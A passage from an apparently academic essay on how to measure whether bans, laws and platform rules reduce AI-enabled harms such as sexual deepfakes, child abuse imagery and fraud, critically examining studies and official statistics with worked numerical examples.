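| Offenders ignore borders | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0% |

In the last row, the estimate would be zero even if the ban had stopped every offender in Italy, because victims in both countries would benefit equally. Finding no effect on international fraud would therefore be almost no evidence about whether ChatGPT helps fraudsters. Regional launches have the same problem. If a company had released an AI tool in Britain before Australia, British offenders could have used it against Australians immediately.

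Counting crimes by the offender's location would solve the problem, but victims rarely know where the offender is, and the Cambridge decoys do not record it. AbuseIPDB records the IP address each attack comes from, so researchers could in principle compare attacks from Italian addresses with attacks from French ones. But attackers often work through other people's hijacked computers, so an attack from an Italian address may come from someone outside Italy using a poorly protected router there. Arrest records identify offenders, but usually long after the crime and only the few whom the police catch.

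Permanent blocks are less useful than temporary ones. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that China, Russia and North Korea had no legal access to ChatGPT before the Italian ban, but those countries differ from Europe in other ways that could affect crime, as the large and small towns differed in the lottery example. Blocks that follow a scandal are also hard to interpret. Several countries banned Grok in January 2026 after it produced a burst of sexualised images, and the number of new images might have fallen from that peak without any ban.

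### Harm inside one school

Some AI misuse does stay in one place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes schools where students used "nudify" apps to turn ordinary photographs of classmates, most of them female, into fake nudes. Asia News Network's *Some minors in Japan using AI to generate sexual images of peers* (2025) reports that a primary-school boy allegedly made such an image of an older girl in his sports class and posted it in a group chat. According to Jiji Press's *Child Sexual Deepfakes More than Double in Japan in 1st Half* (2026), schoolmates were the suspects in 83 of the 123 cases involving children that Japanese police handled in those six months.

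For these cases h is close to 1 and s is close to 0, so a ban or a delayed launch would affect both offender and victim. Stalking and harassment by former partners would often fit this pattern too. The Italian ban cannot be used to test the effect on school deepfakes, because ChatGPT produced only text in spring 2023. The late launch or sudden removal of a popular image tool in one country would be a suitable test.

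Even then, the numbers might be too small. The Japanese total is fewer than five cases a week, or about 19 in a period as long as the Italian ban. If cases occur independently, the standard deviation of that count is the square root of its average, about 4.4, so chance alone would move it by nine or more about one time in twenty. A ban would therefore have to prevent nearly half of all cases to be distinguishable from chance, and chance variation in the comparison country would raise that threshold. School holidays would make the effect harder to detect, and news of a ban might lead more victims to come forward, which would hide part of any reduction.

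Local rules make the problem worse. Tokyo Weekender points out that Japan has no national law written specifically for sexual deepfakes. The prefecture of Tottori has banned such images of children by ordinance, which leaves 46 other prefectures for comparison. But Tottori has about 0.4 per cent of Japan's population. At the national rate for early 2026, it would have about one police case a year, which is too few for any statistical method to detect a change. Surveys of students would find more cases than police files do, but they could measure a change only if they had begun before the ordinance took effect.

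### AI images and recorded rape in Japan

One study has tried to link changing exposure to AI images with serious crime. Siddharth Bhattacharya, Yun Young Hur and Gal Oestreicher-Singer used Japanese police data and figures on engagement with images tagged as AI-generated and adults-only. The publisher's public summary of the MIT Sloan Management Review article *The Link Between Explicit AI-Generated Images and Offline Crime* reports statistically significant increases in rape during periods of peak engagement. The summary does not give the size of the increase, name the platform, or describe a comparison group or any checks.

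The article concludes that the images "may have led to" more sexual crime. George Mason University (2026), where Bhattacharya teaches, announced it with the stronger claim that the images had "fueled a rise". Two series that rise together can't support that claim unless the researchers have ruled out several other explanations.

Seasonal changes could produce a correlation between engagement and recorded rapes. If people spend more time online and meet more strangers during holidays, both series could peak in the same months. Delayed reporting is another problem, since a victim may go to the police long after the offence. A study that dates rapes by when the police recorded them could match a peak in engagement with offences from an earlier month.

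In July 2023 Japan also replaced the offence of forcible sexual intercourse with a broader one of non-consensual sexual intercourse, and raised the age of consent from 13 to 16. The number of children who suffered this offence through contacts on social media then tripled to 287 in 2024, according to Jiji Press' *Children Victimized by Social Media-Linked Crimes Down 10.8 Pct*. The total number of children who suffered crimes of any kind through social media fell that year, so much of the tripling probably comes from the new definition. AI-generated images had begun to spread widely less than a year before the law changed, so any national series that covers both events will tend to show AI images and recorded rape increasing together.

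Comparing prefectures within the same month would remove the effect of the new law if police applied it the same way everywhere. This requires figures on how much people in each prefecture looked at AI images. A platform's totals may not reflect even Japan as a whole, since about half of Pixiv's users were outside the country in 2021. Without regional figures or a similar source of comparison, the study's result is a correlation and gives little reason to believe that AI images cause rape.

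### Magazines from vending machines

An earlier study, Morita's *Does Restriction on Sexual Expression Deter Sexual Offenses?* (2018), used regional differences in Japanese rules that limited young people's access to sexual material. About half of Japan's prefectures introduced these rules around 1960, and nearly all the others did so around 1980. The rules made shops keep magazines containing sexual material apart from other books and banned their sale from vending machines, which affected adult customers too.

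Morita used police figures for 1948 to 2015 to estimate that the rules increased forcible indecency, which includes groping and forced kissing, by 16 per cent and had no effect on rape. Morita interprets this to mean that sexual material serves some people as a substitute for offending. This is roughly the opposite of what the study of AI images suggests, though the two findings concern different offences and very different material. The most explicit material was illegal throughout Japan for the whole period, so the prefectures' rules changed access only to milder magazines.

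One strength of the design is that the later prefectures adopted the rules mainly because of motorcycle gangs, which Morita argues had nothing to do with sexual offences. But the rules also banned young people from going out at night, and the police used that ban to break up the gangs. More contact with teenagers could have led police to discover more minor sexual offences, which would look like an increase in crime. This would also fit the absence of any change in rape, if closer policing mostly uncovers minor offences that victims would otherwise not report.

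The comparison group is also small. After about 1980 only Nagano had no such rules, and Morita had a full set of variables only from 1975. The analysis with those variables therefore mostly compares prefectures that adopted the rules late with ones that had adopted them about twenty years earlier. If the early rules were still changing behaviour, that comparison is open to staggered-adoption bias.

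Morita also describes a Norwegian study by Bhuller and others with the opposite result: internet use was associated with substantially more reports, charges and convictions for rape and other sex crimes, possibly because people viewed more pornography. This evidence is more relevant to AI images because people viewed the material online, but internet access also changes how people meet and how easily they can report a crime. Morita considers a prefecture's limits on internet use "almost meaningless", because they carry no penalties and a website's customers can be anywhere.

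## The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the closure of MrDeepfakes, 2025–2026

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. President Trump had already indicated he would sign it, so the vote made the law almost certain. The Act took effect on 19 May, but the removal duty began a year later.

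MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes, closed on 5 May 2025, a week after the vote. The site announced that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn its service. It had opened in 2018, a week after Reddit banned the forum r/deepfakes. Many of the forum's members moved to MrDeepfakes, as Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian recount in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026).

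In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) treated the vote on the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the closure of MrDeepfakes as a single event. They concluded that posting had moved to other sites and had not declined.

### Three forums that stayed open

The two researchers counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025, a total of 48 weeks, of which 23 came after the vote. They used three sites and withheld the names of two of them to avoid sending them visitors:

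- Website A is a forum with a section called "Fakes/AI/Deepfakes", which accepts only images of adults who are well known enough to meet its rules.
- Website B is an image site where users choose the tags for their own uploads. The relevant tags are "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities".
- 4chan is an anonymous message board. On its "Adult Requests" board, people ask strangers to find or make sexual images. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts, 86.1 per cent asked for a sexual deepfake, often of a girlfriend, colleague or classmate.

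For each of these categories, the researchers built a synthetic control from the other pornography on the same site. Anything that affects the whole site, such as a change in its search ranking, should then affect both sides of the comparison. To judge whether a gap was unusual, they calculated

ratio = average squared gap after the vote ÷ average squared gap before it

and ranked it against the ratios for the site's other categories, as in the placebo rankings for gun laws. Dividing by the earlier gap means that a category doesn't rank highly just because its synthetic version never matched it.

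| Site and category | Outcome | Average weekly gap | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, "Fakes/AI/Deepfakes" | Posts | +737.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, "Fakes/AI/Deepfakes" | New contributors | +111.2 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +102.7 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | New contributors | +11.1 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
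| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −64.8 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, "Adult Requests" | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

"New contributors" are people who had not posted in the previous two months. The researchers could not count new contributors on 4chan because its users are anonymous. They also dropped the contributor figures for "Fakes" and "Celebrities" because the synthetic versions fitted badly.

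The extra posts equal about half of the category's average over the whole period on Website A, just over a tenth for "AI-generated" on Website B, and about a third on 4chan.

Five of the seven outcomes rank first. Random rankings would produce about 0.26 first places on average, so luck is a poor explanation for the results as a whole. The 4chan result is weak on its own, because with only nine comparison boards, even first place gives a p-value of 0.10. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro still call it significant because they count any result that reaches the lowest attainable p-value, a rule under which ranking first out of two would also be significant.

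### A law and a closure with opposite effects

The Act should discourage people from posting deepfakes anywhere. The closure of MrDeepfakes should increase posts on the sites that remain. The study measures the sum of the two:

change on an open site = posts displaced by the closure + effect of the law

On Website A, the combined change is +737 posts a week. If the closure sent 900 posts a week to the site, the law prevented 163. If it sent 500, the other 237 came from something else or, less plausibly, from the law. The two events were a week apart and the data are weekly, so only about one observation separates them.

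Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that their design cannot isolate the effect of either event, but argue that such large and lasting increases still point to the two events together. That is reasonable if the question is whether deepfakes declined on these sites after April 2025. It doesn't support a claim about the Act alone, yet their results sections say that its passage "caused" the increases on Website B and 4chan.

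In May 2025 Civitai, a site where people share AI image models, also removed models made to depict real people, so the combined event may have had a third part. Someone who could no longer download a model of a particular actress had a new reason to ask for pictures of her on 4chan.

The law could also have changed the comparison categories. It covers real intimate images as well as fake ones, and Website B's comparison pool includes tags such as "Voyeur", "Upskirt" and "Homemade". If the Act discouraged people from uploading real images taken or shared without consent, the synthetic control would fall, and deepfakes would seem to rise even if their number stayed the same. Conversely, if newcomers from MrDeepfakes also posted ordinary pornography, the synthetic control would rise and hide some of the growth in deepfakes.

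### A rise that began in March

Posts on Website A began to diverge from the synthetic control in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. The gap was obvious by mid-April, when MrDeepfakes was still open.

One possible reason is British. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, a wide range of websites had to assess their risk of hosting illegal content by 16 March 2025. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore repeated the analysis with that date as the start of the event:

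| Website A | Start on 28 April | Start on 16 March |
|---|---|---|
| Extra posts a week | 737.1 | 762.7 |
| Ratio for posts | 79.1 | 634.9 |
| Extra new contributors a week | 111.2 | 102.7 |
| Ratio for new contributors | 25.8 | 201.7 |

They take the similar averages as a sign that the increase is robust, although they cannot say which law prompted it. But the same figures weaken the case that the vote and the closure caused it. If there had been no surplus before the vote, adding the preceding six weeks to the "after" period would have diluted the average to 737.1 × 23/29, or about 585 extra posts, but it rose to 763. This is only a rough check because the two runs use different weights, but it suggests that much of the surplus was there before either event. The ratios also support an earlier start. They are about eight times higher with the March date, probably because the weeks in which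 the fit was already failing no longer count as "before".

The researchers suggest that users may have anticipated the American law, which the Senate had passed in February. This is plausible because Website A appears to operate from Belize and, as far as they could tell, ignores removal requests, so people who expected trouble elsewhere might have moved there early. But when Craigslist closed its personals section before FOSTA took effect, anyone could see who was reacting and why. Here the only sign of anticipation is the early rise itself, which something else in March could also have caused. Matching usernames between MrDeepfakes and Website A would test this more directly, because many people keep the same name when they move.

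Better AI tools are another possible explanation, and the comparison categories cannot account for them. Wan, a video model that anyone can download, came out in early 2025. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) attributed 66.5 per cent of the sexual deepfake videos on 4chan's requests board to Wan. A tool like this would increase posts in a deepfake section but have little effect on sections about TikTok or Twitch. The deepfake section would then rank first in the placebo test because its technology was improving fastest. A fairer comparison would be AI-generated pornography of invented people, which benefits from the same tools but has no victim for the Act to protect.

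### Tags, and eleven days offline

Part of Website B's increase could be of that harmless kind. Its "AI-generated" tag covers anything made with AI tools, and the site doesn't tell users to limit it to depictions of real people. The "Fakes" tag, for images altered to look like someone else, is closer to the definition of a sexual deepfake, and it showed no detectable change. The "AI-generated" tag was also fairly new, so part of its growth may come from users getting used to applying it.

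Users may also have relabelled their posts. After the vote, "Celebrities" fell 64.8 posts a week below its synthetic control, while "AI-generated" rose 102.7 above its own. If uploaders swapped the first tag for the second because a celebrity's name now seemed risky, relabelling could explain up to 63 per cent of the rise. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro accept that they cannot rule this out, and they warn against adding the gaps together because one post can carry several tags. Relabelling is a much smaller problem on Website A, where rules set out what belongs in each section.

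An incident took all of 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, which complicates the comparison there. The site came back three days before the vote, so the "before" period ends with almost two empty weeks and the "after" period begins with a recovery. The synthetic control should account for this if every board recovered at the same speed. A board full of requests may have recovered faster because people had saved up requests during the outage, but an eleven-day backlog cannot explain a surplus that averaged 3,294 posts a week over 23 weeks.

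The increase could be part of a long upward trend. In early 2026, Cui and colleagues collected 80,366 posts from the same board in 41 days. That is about 13,700 a week, roughly a third more than the average in the earlier study. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) cites research by the monitoring group Open Measures that found daily activity nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026. The two sources disagree about the size of the growth, but growth that continued for a year looks more like the spread of a technology than a reaction to one week in spring.

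There are also more posts than deepfakes. Cui and colleagues studied 80,366 posts, which included source photographs, memes and conversation as well as 24,105 sexual deepfakes, or about three deepfakes for every ten posts. At that rate, 3,294 extra posts would contain about 990 deepfakes.

### Subtracting what MrDeepfakes lost

As with sites X and Y earlier, growth on the open sites does not show that the total number of posts grew, because it does not account for the posts MrDeepfakes lost.

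Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro do not make this subtraction week by week, but their figures allow a rough version. Over about seven years, 1,880 contributors made 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes, or about 134 a week. Website A and the "AI-generated" tag on Website B together gained 840 posts a week. The total could have fallen only if the weekly number of posts on MrDeepfakes in 2025 was more than six times its lifetime average.

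That isn't impossible, since the site may have grown a lot in its last years. A post may also mean something different there, because MrDeepfakes was built around producers who uploaded videos, while a post on the other sites can be a single picture or a link. Still, a large fall in the number of posts is unlikely given the figures, and the researchers' conclusion seems right on this point.

The same figures make it unlikely that the activity simply moved. Website A gained 111.2 more new contributors a week than expected, or about 2,560 over 23 weeks. That is more than the number of people who had ever posted on MrDeepfakes, although it counts some people twice if they returned after two months away. Most of the extra contributors must have been people who had only watched before or who had no connection to MrDeepfakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe both displacement and net growth, but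 the net growth has no clear link to either event.

The figures also don't measure how many people saw the images. The researchers suggest that the rise in requests means the audience grew too, but the closure could have reduced the number of viewers even as the number of posts rose. Earlier research that they quote describes MrDeepfakes as the top search result for celebrity sexual deepfakes, while Website A hides its deepfake section from visitors without an account. For a victim, an image that classmates or employers can find with one search is probably worse than one they would need an account to see.

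Some of the activity is hidden from public view. Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, analysed 282,154 posts from a deepfake thread on another 4chan board between June and November 2025. Some established users said they were moving their more extreme images to private groups on Session, an encrypted messaging app. One said this "isn't technically covered in the law". Others dismissed the Act because they had heard of no arrests. These remarks come from people who were still posting, so they leave out anyone the Act persuaded to stop. Even if public posts had fallen, that would not have been good evidence that the Act had worked, because some of the activity could have moved to private groups.

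### Too few states left to compare

Nearly every American state now has a law on sexual deepfakes, and Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 such laws. Few states are left to serve as a comparison, which weakens the advantage of studying state laws instead of a federal one. If three states had no law, a placebo ranking of one new law against them could not give a p-value below 1/4. The federal Act has also covered those three states since May 2025, so they no longer show what happens without a law.

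The useful period is therefore the years before May 2025, when states adopted laws at different times. Researchers could use the methods for staggered adoption, but they would face three problems.

First, they would need counts of victims in each state from before the laws. Forum posts can't provide these, because the posters' states are unknown and the people pictured may live elsewhere. Second, the laws differ. Ding and colleagues point out that several criminalize creating such images but don't clearly define the creator, who could be the user, the app's operator or the model's developer. A regression with a single "law" variable would average over laws that do different things. Third, 48 states already had some law against image-based sexual abuse by 2023. Where an older law already covered some deepfakes, the new one changed less than a before-and-after comparison would assume.

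Researchers could in principle study the federal Act through differences in exposure, as in the study of Backpage's closure. The Act changed the law more in states with no deepfake law than in states that already had a strict one. But this design depends on the same few states.

### 5,872 parliamentarians in one week

Europe offers more variation, since some countries have passed deepfake laws and others have not. Shultz, of the Berlin think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, used this variation in an audit of 5,872 members of the national parliaments of all 27 EU countries. Between 16 and 20 July 2026, he searched for their names on 160 websites known for deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures or secretly taken photographs. As a check, he also searched for 100 invented names. The only matches were seven that happened to belong to real adult performers.

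The audit linked 147 members from 22 countries to sexual deepfakes, 138 of them women. Saliou reports in *Union européenne : 138 députées victimes de deepfakes pornographiques* (2026) that this represented 7.3 per cent of female members and 0.2 per cent of male members. After adjusting for age, political prominence and other factors, Shultz estimated that the odds for women were 33 times those for men. Female ministers and party leaders were more exposed than other women.

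Members in countries with deepfake laws, such as France and Italy, were no less exposed than other members. Shultz concludes that passing a law does not guarantee protection, and blames weak enforcement. A later brief from the same think tank describes legal bans in a heading as "important but ineffective".

A comparison made on a single date can't show this, because it contains no information about change. In an invented example, suppose that these percentages of women members were exposed:

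| | Before the laws | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that passed a law | 10% | 7% |
| Countries that did not | 4% | 7% |

The audit would find 7 per cent in both groups. Difference-in-differences would give (7 − 10) − (7 − 4) = −6 percentage points, a very large benefit. The example is plausible because a parliament whose own members have been victims has more reason to pass a law. Equal exposure in July 2026 is also compatible with laws that did nothing or made matters worse.

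The audit's measure of exposure would also miss much of what a law could achieve, because it counts whatever a search still finds, including images from before the law. Italy created its offence only in October 2025, nine months before the search. A search can also find traces of deleted images. *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes* (Rochel, 2026) reports that the audit found live fake images or videos in only 38 cases. The others involved leftover search results, or pages that placed a politician's photograph and biography next to a link to a "nudifier" app. If a law led a website to delete an image but Google kept listing it, the audit would still count that politician as exposed.

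Another limitation is that laws vary only by country, so the audit has 27 observations for this question rather than 5,872. The offenders may also live abroad, the same problem that made Italy's ChatGPT ban a poor test for fraud.

The think tank soon repeated its search for 720 members of the European Parliament, in late September 2026. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) linked one in six of the women to sexual deepfakes, compared with one in fourteen in the national parliaments. The difference does not show a rise since July, because the second search covered different people and 200 websites instead of 160. The second search found images still online of eight members, all women. For ten members, it also returned results from CFAKE, a deepfake site that the authorities had seized nearly four months earlier.

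Repeated audits could be much more useful if they kept the same names and websites and counted live images separately. Rochel reports that an EU-wide ban on nudifier apps applies from 2 December 2026, and the July and September searches provide a baseline for measuring its effect. But the ban takes effect in all 27 countries on the same day, so the comparison group would have to be parliamentarians outside the EU.

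### Civitai's ban on real people

A single company's decision is sometimes easier to study than a law, because the company's rivals do not change their rules on the same day. Civitai's ban of May 2025 removed a large supply of downloadable models made to depict particular people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) had found almost 35,000 such models, most of them on Civitai, with nearly 15 million downloads since late 2022. Most are small add-on files that enable an image generator to reproduce one person's appearance, and 20 photographs can be enough to make one.

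Medeiros and colleagues found that mentions of models, add-ons and places to share them rose briefly in the 4chan thread in July and August 2025. They suggest that Civitai's ban may have displaced this activity to 4chan. Their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they cannot compare the rise with activity before it. The rise also came later than displacement would suggest, since people who lost access in May would presumably have started looking for replacements before July.

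The users' comments are better evidence. One wrote in July that since the ban "we had to make private new ones", and could not find add-ons for two celebrities. The ban evidently made extra work for this person and may have prevented some images of the two women. The thread's guides linked to 156 add-ons depicting 141 female celebrities, a small number compared with 35,000, though other collections surely exist.

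The breadth of Civitai's ban affects which outcome an evaluation should measure. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examined the site's "bounties", in which users offer rewards for custom content. Of the 321 bounties for deepfakes of real people, 297 were not marked as sexual. A model requested for innocent portraits can still produce nudes, so an evaluation that counted only requests marked as sexual would miss most of the relevant supply.

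Medeiros and colleagues also describe a nudifier app that had dominated promotion in the Reddit forums they studied. In October 2025 its operator claimed the right to cancel users' credits, and mentions of the app fell sharply. The researchers infer that action by providers can reduce the spread of such tools. The other apps provide a comparison, which the Civitai data lack. But two thirds of the posts about these apps contained referral links, which can earn the poster free credits, so people had less reason to advertise once the credits became unreliable. The number of fake nudes may not have changed, especially since some users moved to other apps.

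### Grok, the removal duty and Minnesota

In January 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, limited Grok's ability to edit pictures of people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate had estimated that the chatbot produced three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. That burst is a bad baseline for measuring the effect of the limits, as it is for the national bans on Grok. An evaluation would need daily samples from before and after the burst, and a count of similar images made with other tools.

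The 4chan data of Cui and colleagues cannot fill the gap, because they start on 27 January, after the limits. They do suggest that displaced users could move to the Stable Diffusion family, a group of freely downloadable models that produced over 40 per cent of the deepfake images on the requests board. People who run such models on their own computers do not depend on xAI's rules. But the people who used Grok through X may be quite different from 4chan users. Many may have joined in only because the tool was easy to reach, and even a small obstacle could be enough to stop them.

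The effect of the platforms' 48-hour removal duty is also hard to separate from other changes. The duty began on 19 May 2026, and 4chan's requests board closed the same month, according to Shultz. CFAKE was seized in June. Comparing deepfakes online in spring and autumn would measure the combined effect of all three changes, not the duty alone. Britain is a poor control because it now has its own 48-hour rule.

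The time between a victim's report and the removal of the image would be a better outcome to measure, since the duty directly affects it and the closure of another site should hardly change it. The effect should be largest on mainstream platforms, because Website A ignores requests and most 4chan threads disappear within days anyway, often before anyone could process a request.

Minnesota's ban on nudification tools took effect in August 2026, and the other 49 states can serve as a comparison as long as they do not copy it. Ranking Minnesota's change in outcomes against theirs, as a placebo test, could give a p-value as low as 2 per cent. Visits to nudifier sites would be the easiest outcome to measure, but a teenager in Minnesota who used a VPN to get round the ban would appear to be in another state. Difference-in-differences would count that teenager twice, as a fall in visits in Minnesota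 and a rise elsewhere. Surveys that ask students in Minnesota and neighbouring states whether anyone has made a fake nude of them would avoid this error, because a victim's answer does not depend on the offender's apparent location.

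## What official counts of AI-enabled crime measure, 2024–2026

Every design needs a count of the harm, and for most AI misuse that count comes from police forces, hotlines or volunteers. They don't count the same things. The criminologist Marie-Helen Maras, in *AI crime*, points out that no standard definitions, categories or recording rules exist, and answers the question of how common such crime is with "we don't really know". Any record of it is a product of three numbers:

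recorded AI cases = offences involving AI × share that reach the body × share of those it recognises as AI

The count can rise because any one of the three has risen.

### More reports without more offences

Suppose offenders commit 1,000 offences a month and victims report 10 per cent of them, which gives 100 reports. If the police then introduce a simpler reporting form and victims report 15 per cent, the police receive 150 reports, a rise of 50 per cent with no added harm.

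Difference-in-differences removes this reporting effect only if it is the same in both groups. It won't be if the law under study encourages people to report. After a deepfake law passes, victims can expect the police to take them seriously, and the removal duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act gives them a practical reason to complain. In the invented example below, a law prevents a fifth of offences and also raises reporting from 10 to 15 per cent.

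| | Offences before | Offences after | Reports before | Reports after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with the law | 1,000 | 800 | 100 | 120 |
| State without it | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

The law prevents 200 offences a month, but the estimate from the reports is (120 − 100) − (100 − 100) = +20, so the law seems to have done harm. On a logarithmic scale the two effects simply add up:

ln(0.8) + ln(1.5) = −0.22 + 0.41 = +0.18

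The law would have to prevent a third of all offences just to keep the number of reports at 100. Checking earlier trends doesn't help, because they can be parallel until the law changes and reporting changes with it.

### Thirteen videos, then 3,443

The Internet Watch Foundation, the British hotline, found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. This is a 265-fold increase, but the hotline's other figures look very different.

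| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with realistic AI imagery | 193 | 491 | – |
| AI videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| AI still images | 6,994 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| AI videos and images together | 7,007 | 8,029 | – |

The last two figures for 2024 come from subtracting the 2025 figures from the IWF's two-year total of 15,036. All AI material together grew by about 14 per cent in 2025, while still images fell by a third. The IWF suggests that offenders may have switched from images to videos when developers released several open-source video models that year, but says this is its analysts' impression and not something they record. If they did, many of the new videos replaced images, but that doesn't make the change harmless. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* puts 65 per cent of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, against 43 per cent of other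 videos.

The count also depends on where a small team looks. The IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* lists 17 analysts, who both search for material and respond to reports from the public. One report can contain many files. The number of AI reports rose 2.5-fold in 2025, while the average number of videos per report rose about a hundredfold, from 0.07 to 7, so a few large collections could account for much of the increase in videos. The number of files also doesn't measure the number of victims or offenders, because changing a single pixel creates a new image with its own digital fingerprint, and some creators make large sets of images of the same child.

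Euronews' *Infinite violations* (2026) reports that analysts label an image as AI-generated if it contains obvious mistakes or if the victim says so, among other signs, but better models make fewer mistakes. According to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, analysts used to recognise many AI images by their polished look, but in 2025 they also saw grainy, badly lit ones that resembled ordinary photographs. AI images made up 1 per cent of the 449,298 abuse images recorded that year. If analysts had failed to recognise AI in 1 per cent of the others, the true number of AI images would be about 9,000, nearly twice the recorded number. The fall in still images could therefore be partly or wholly due to analysts recognising a smaller share of them as AI-generated.

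Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, compares 6,310 images over six months in early 2026 with 4,512 in all of 2025. The annual report gives a slightly higher 2025 total of 4,586. Because 2025 was a low year for still images, comparing against it makes the rise look steeper. The pace in early 2026 was 1.8 times that of 2024, which is still a large increase.

Even the number of reports varies between publications. Digital Watch's figures were 199 for 2024 and 426 for 2025. The differences are too small to reverse the trend, but a researcher fitting a time series would need figures from a single edition.

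### Police cases in Japanese schools

Japan's police handled 123 cases of sexual deepfakes of children in the first half of 2026, more than the 114 in all of 2025. School holidays probably affect the numbers, so it is better to compare the same half of each year. Police handled 60 cases in the first half of 2025, so the number roughly doubled. If cases occur independently, the increase of 63 is more than four times its standard deviation and very unlikely to be due to chance.

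A reporting effect is a much more likely explanation. The National Police Agency published its first figures on these cases in December 2025 and said it would produce flyers and warn pupils in school talks, according to Jiji Press' *Over Half of Deepfakes with Under-18 Victims Made by Classmates*. The agency had counted 79 cases by the end of September. If the later total of 114 uses the same definition, the police recorded 35 cases from October to December, or about 12 a month. They recorded about 20 a month over the next six months.

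Nobody knows what share of victims went to the police before or after this publicity. The Grok scandal of January 2026, in the same period, could have increased both offending, by showing teenagers what the tools can do, and reporting, by showing victims that other people took the matter seriously. The school talks may also have deterred some pupils, which would hide part of a real increase.

The police often can't tell how someone made an image. Of the first 79 cases, they confirmed generative AI in 14 and image-editing apps in two. They did not identify the method in the other 63, though they believed most of those were AI-generated too. The method hardly matters to the victim, but a study of marginal risk has to separate the fakes that need AI from those that a pupil could have made with a photo editor in 2020, which can't be done from the records for four fifths of these cases.

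### Any complaint that mentions AI

Americans can report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). It received 22,364 "AI related" complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). These made up 2.2 per cent of all complaints and 4.3 per cent of all losses.

The FBI calls a complaint AI related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so its count can include crimes that did not use AI and miss crimes that did. A fraudster who promises high returns from an AI trading program may have no AI, but the complaint is counted if the victim repeats the promise in it. A victim who spent months chatting with a bot, believing it was a person, has no reason to mention AI.

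Victims of investment fraud reported losing more than $8 billion, including $632 million in cases where they mentioned AI. The FBI takes the gap as "demonstrating that many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved". That may be true, but the gap can't demonstrate it, because the figures would be the same if fraudsters had used AI in cases making up only 7 per cent of losses and every victim had noticed.

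Recorded AI-enabled crime can fall while the use of AI rises, if victims become less likely to notice it. Suppose fraudsters use AI in 400 out of 1,000 frauds one year, and victims notice it in 10 per cent of those, or 40 cases. The next year they use it in 600, but the voices and messages are better and victims notice it in only 5 per cent, or 30 cases. Recorded cases would fall by a quarter, although the use of AI had grown by half.

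The breakdown by type of crime is also incomplete. The FBI gives each complaint only one crime type, but its table of AI-related complaints by type adds up to 13,496, leaving out 8,868, or 40 per cent of the total. The equivalent table for all complaints leaves out 24 per cent. A comparison of, say, AI romance scams with AI investment scams therefore excludes the 8,868 AI complaints missing from the table.

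The most important limitation for research on causes is that this series has only one year of figures. The report's three-year table for people over 60 notes that the FBI did not capture the AI category in 2023 or 2024. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, cites FBI annual reports for a more than tenfold rise in complaints flagged for synthetic media, but the official AI category can't support that claim with a single year of data. Researchers can't run an interrupted time series on it until the FBI has collected several more years, and by then the most useful "before" period will be long past.

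### 296 deepfake incidents and no denominator

The AI Incident Database is a public collection that volunteers build mainly from news reports. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents of all kinds. Journalists are more likely to cover famous victims and unusual methods, and they cover a subject more when editors become interested in it.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to correct for this with methods that health agencies use on incomplete counts of disease. They took 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 and adjusted for the delay between an event and its report. They then fitted a model of roughly this form:

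expected incidents = exposure × e^(a + b·search interest)

Search interest is how often people looked up "deepfake" on Google, and it stands in for media attention. Exposure is meant to be how much people use deepfake tools. Because nobody records that, the researchers used the number of stars, a kind of public bookmark, that programmers had given eight deepfake projects on GitHub, with older stars counting for less. The "risk signal" is whatever the model didn't explain, and an algorithm looked for dates when its average changed.

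It found a lasting rise beginning in March 2022. For the next 43 months the signal averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its mean, and the researchers classified deepfake incidents as "endemic and unmitigated", a term for a harm that has settled at a high level. But the raw number of incidents stayed close to zero until 2023, so the March 2022 date comes from the adjustments rather than a visible rise in cases.

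Those adjustments are weak. Someone who uses a nudifier website has probably never seen GitHub, and a programmer may star a project without ever running it. Adjusting for search interest can also remove real harm from the estimate, because a wave of deepfakes in schools will make people search for the word. The break still appears when old stars lose their weight faster or slower, but this doesn't test whether stars are related to use.

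An invented example shows why the denominator matters. Incidents rise from 10 to 30 a year, and there were a million users at the start:

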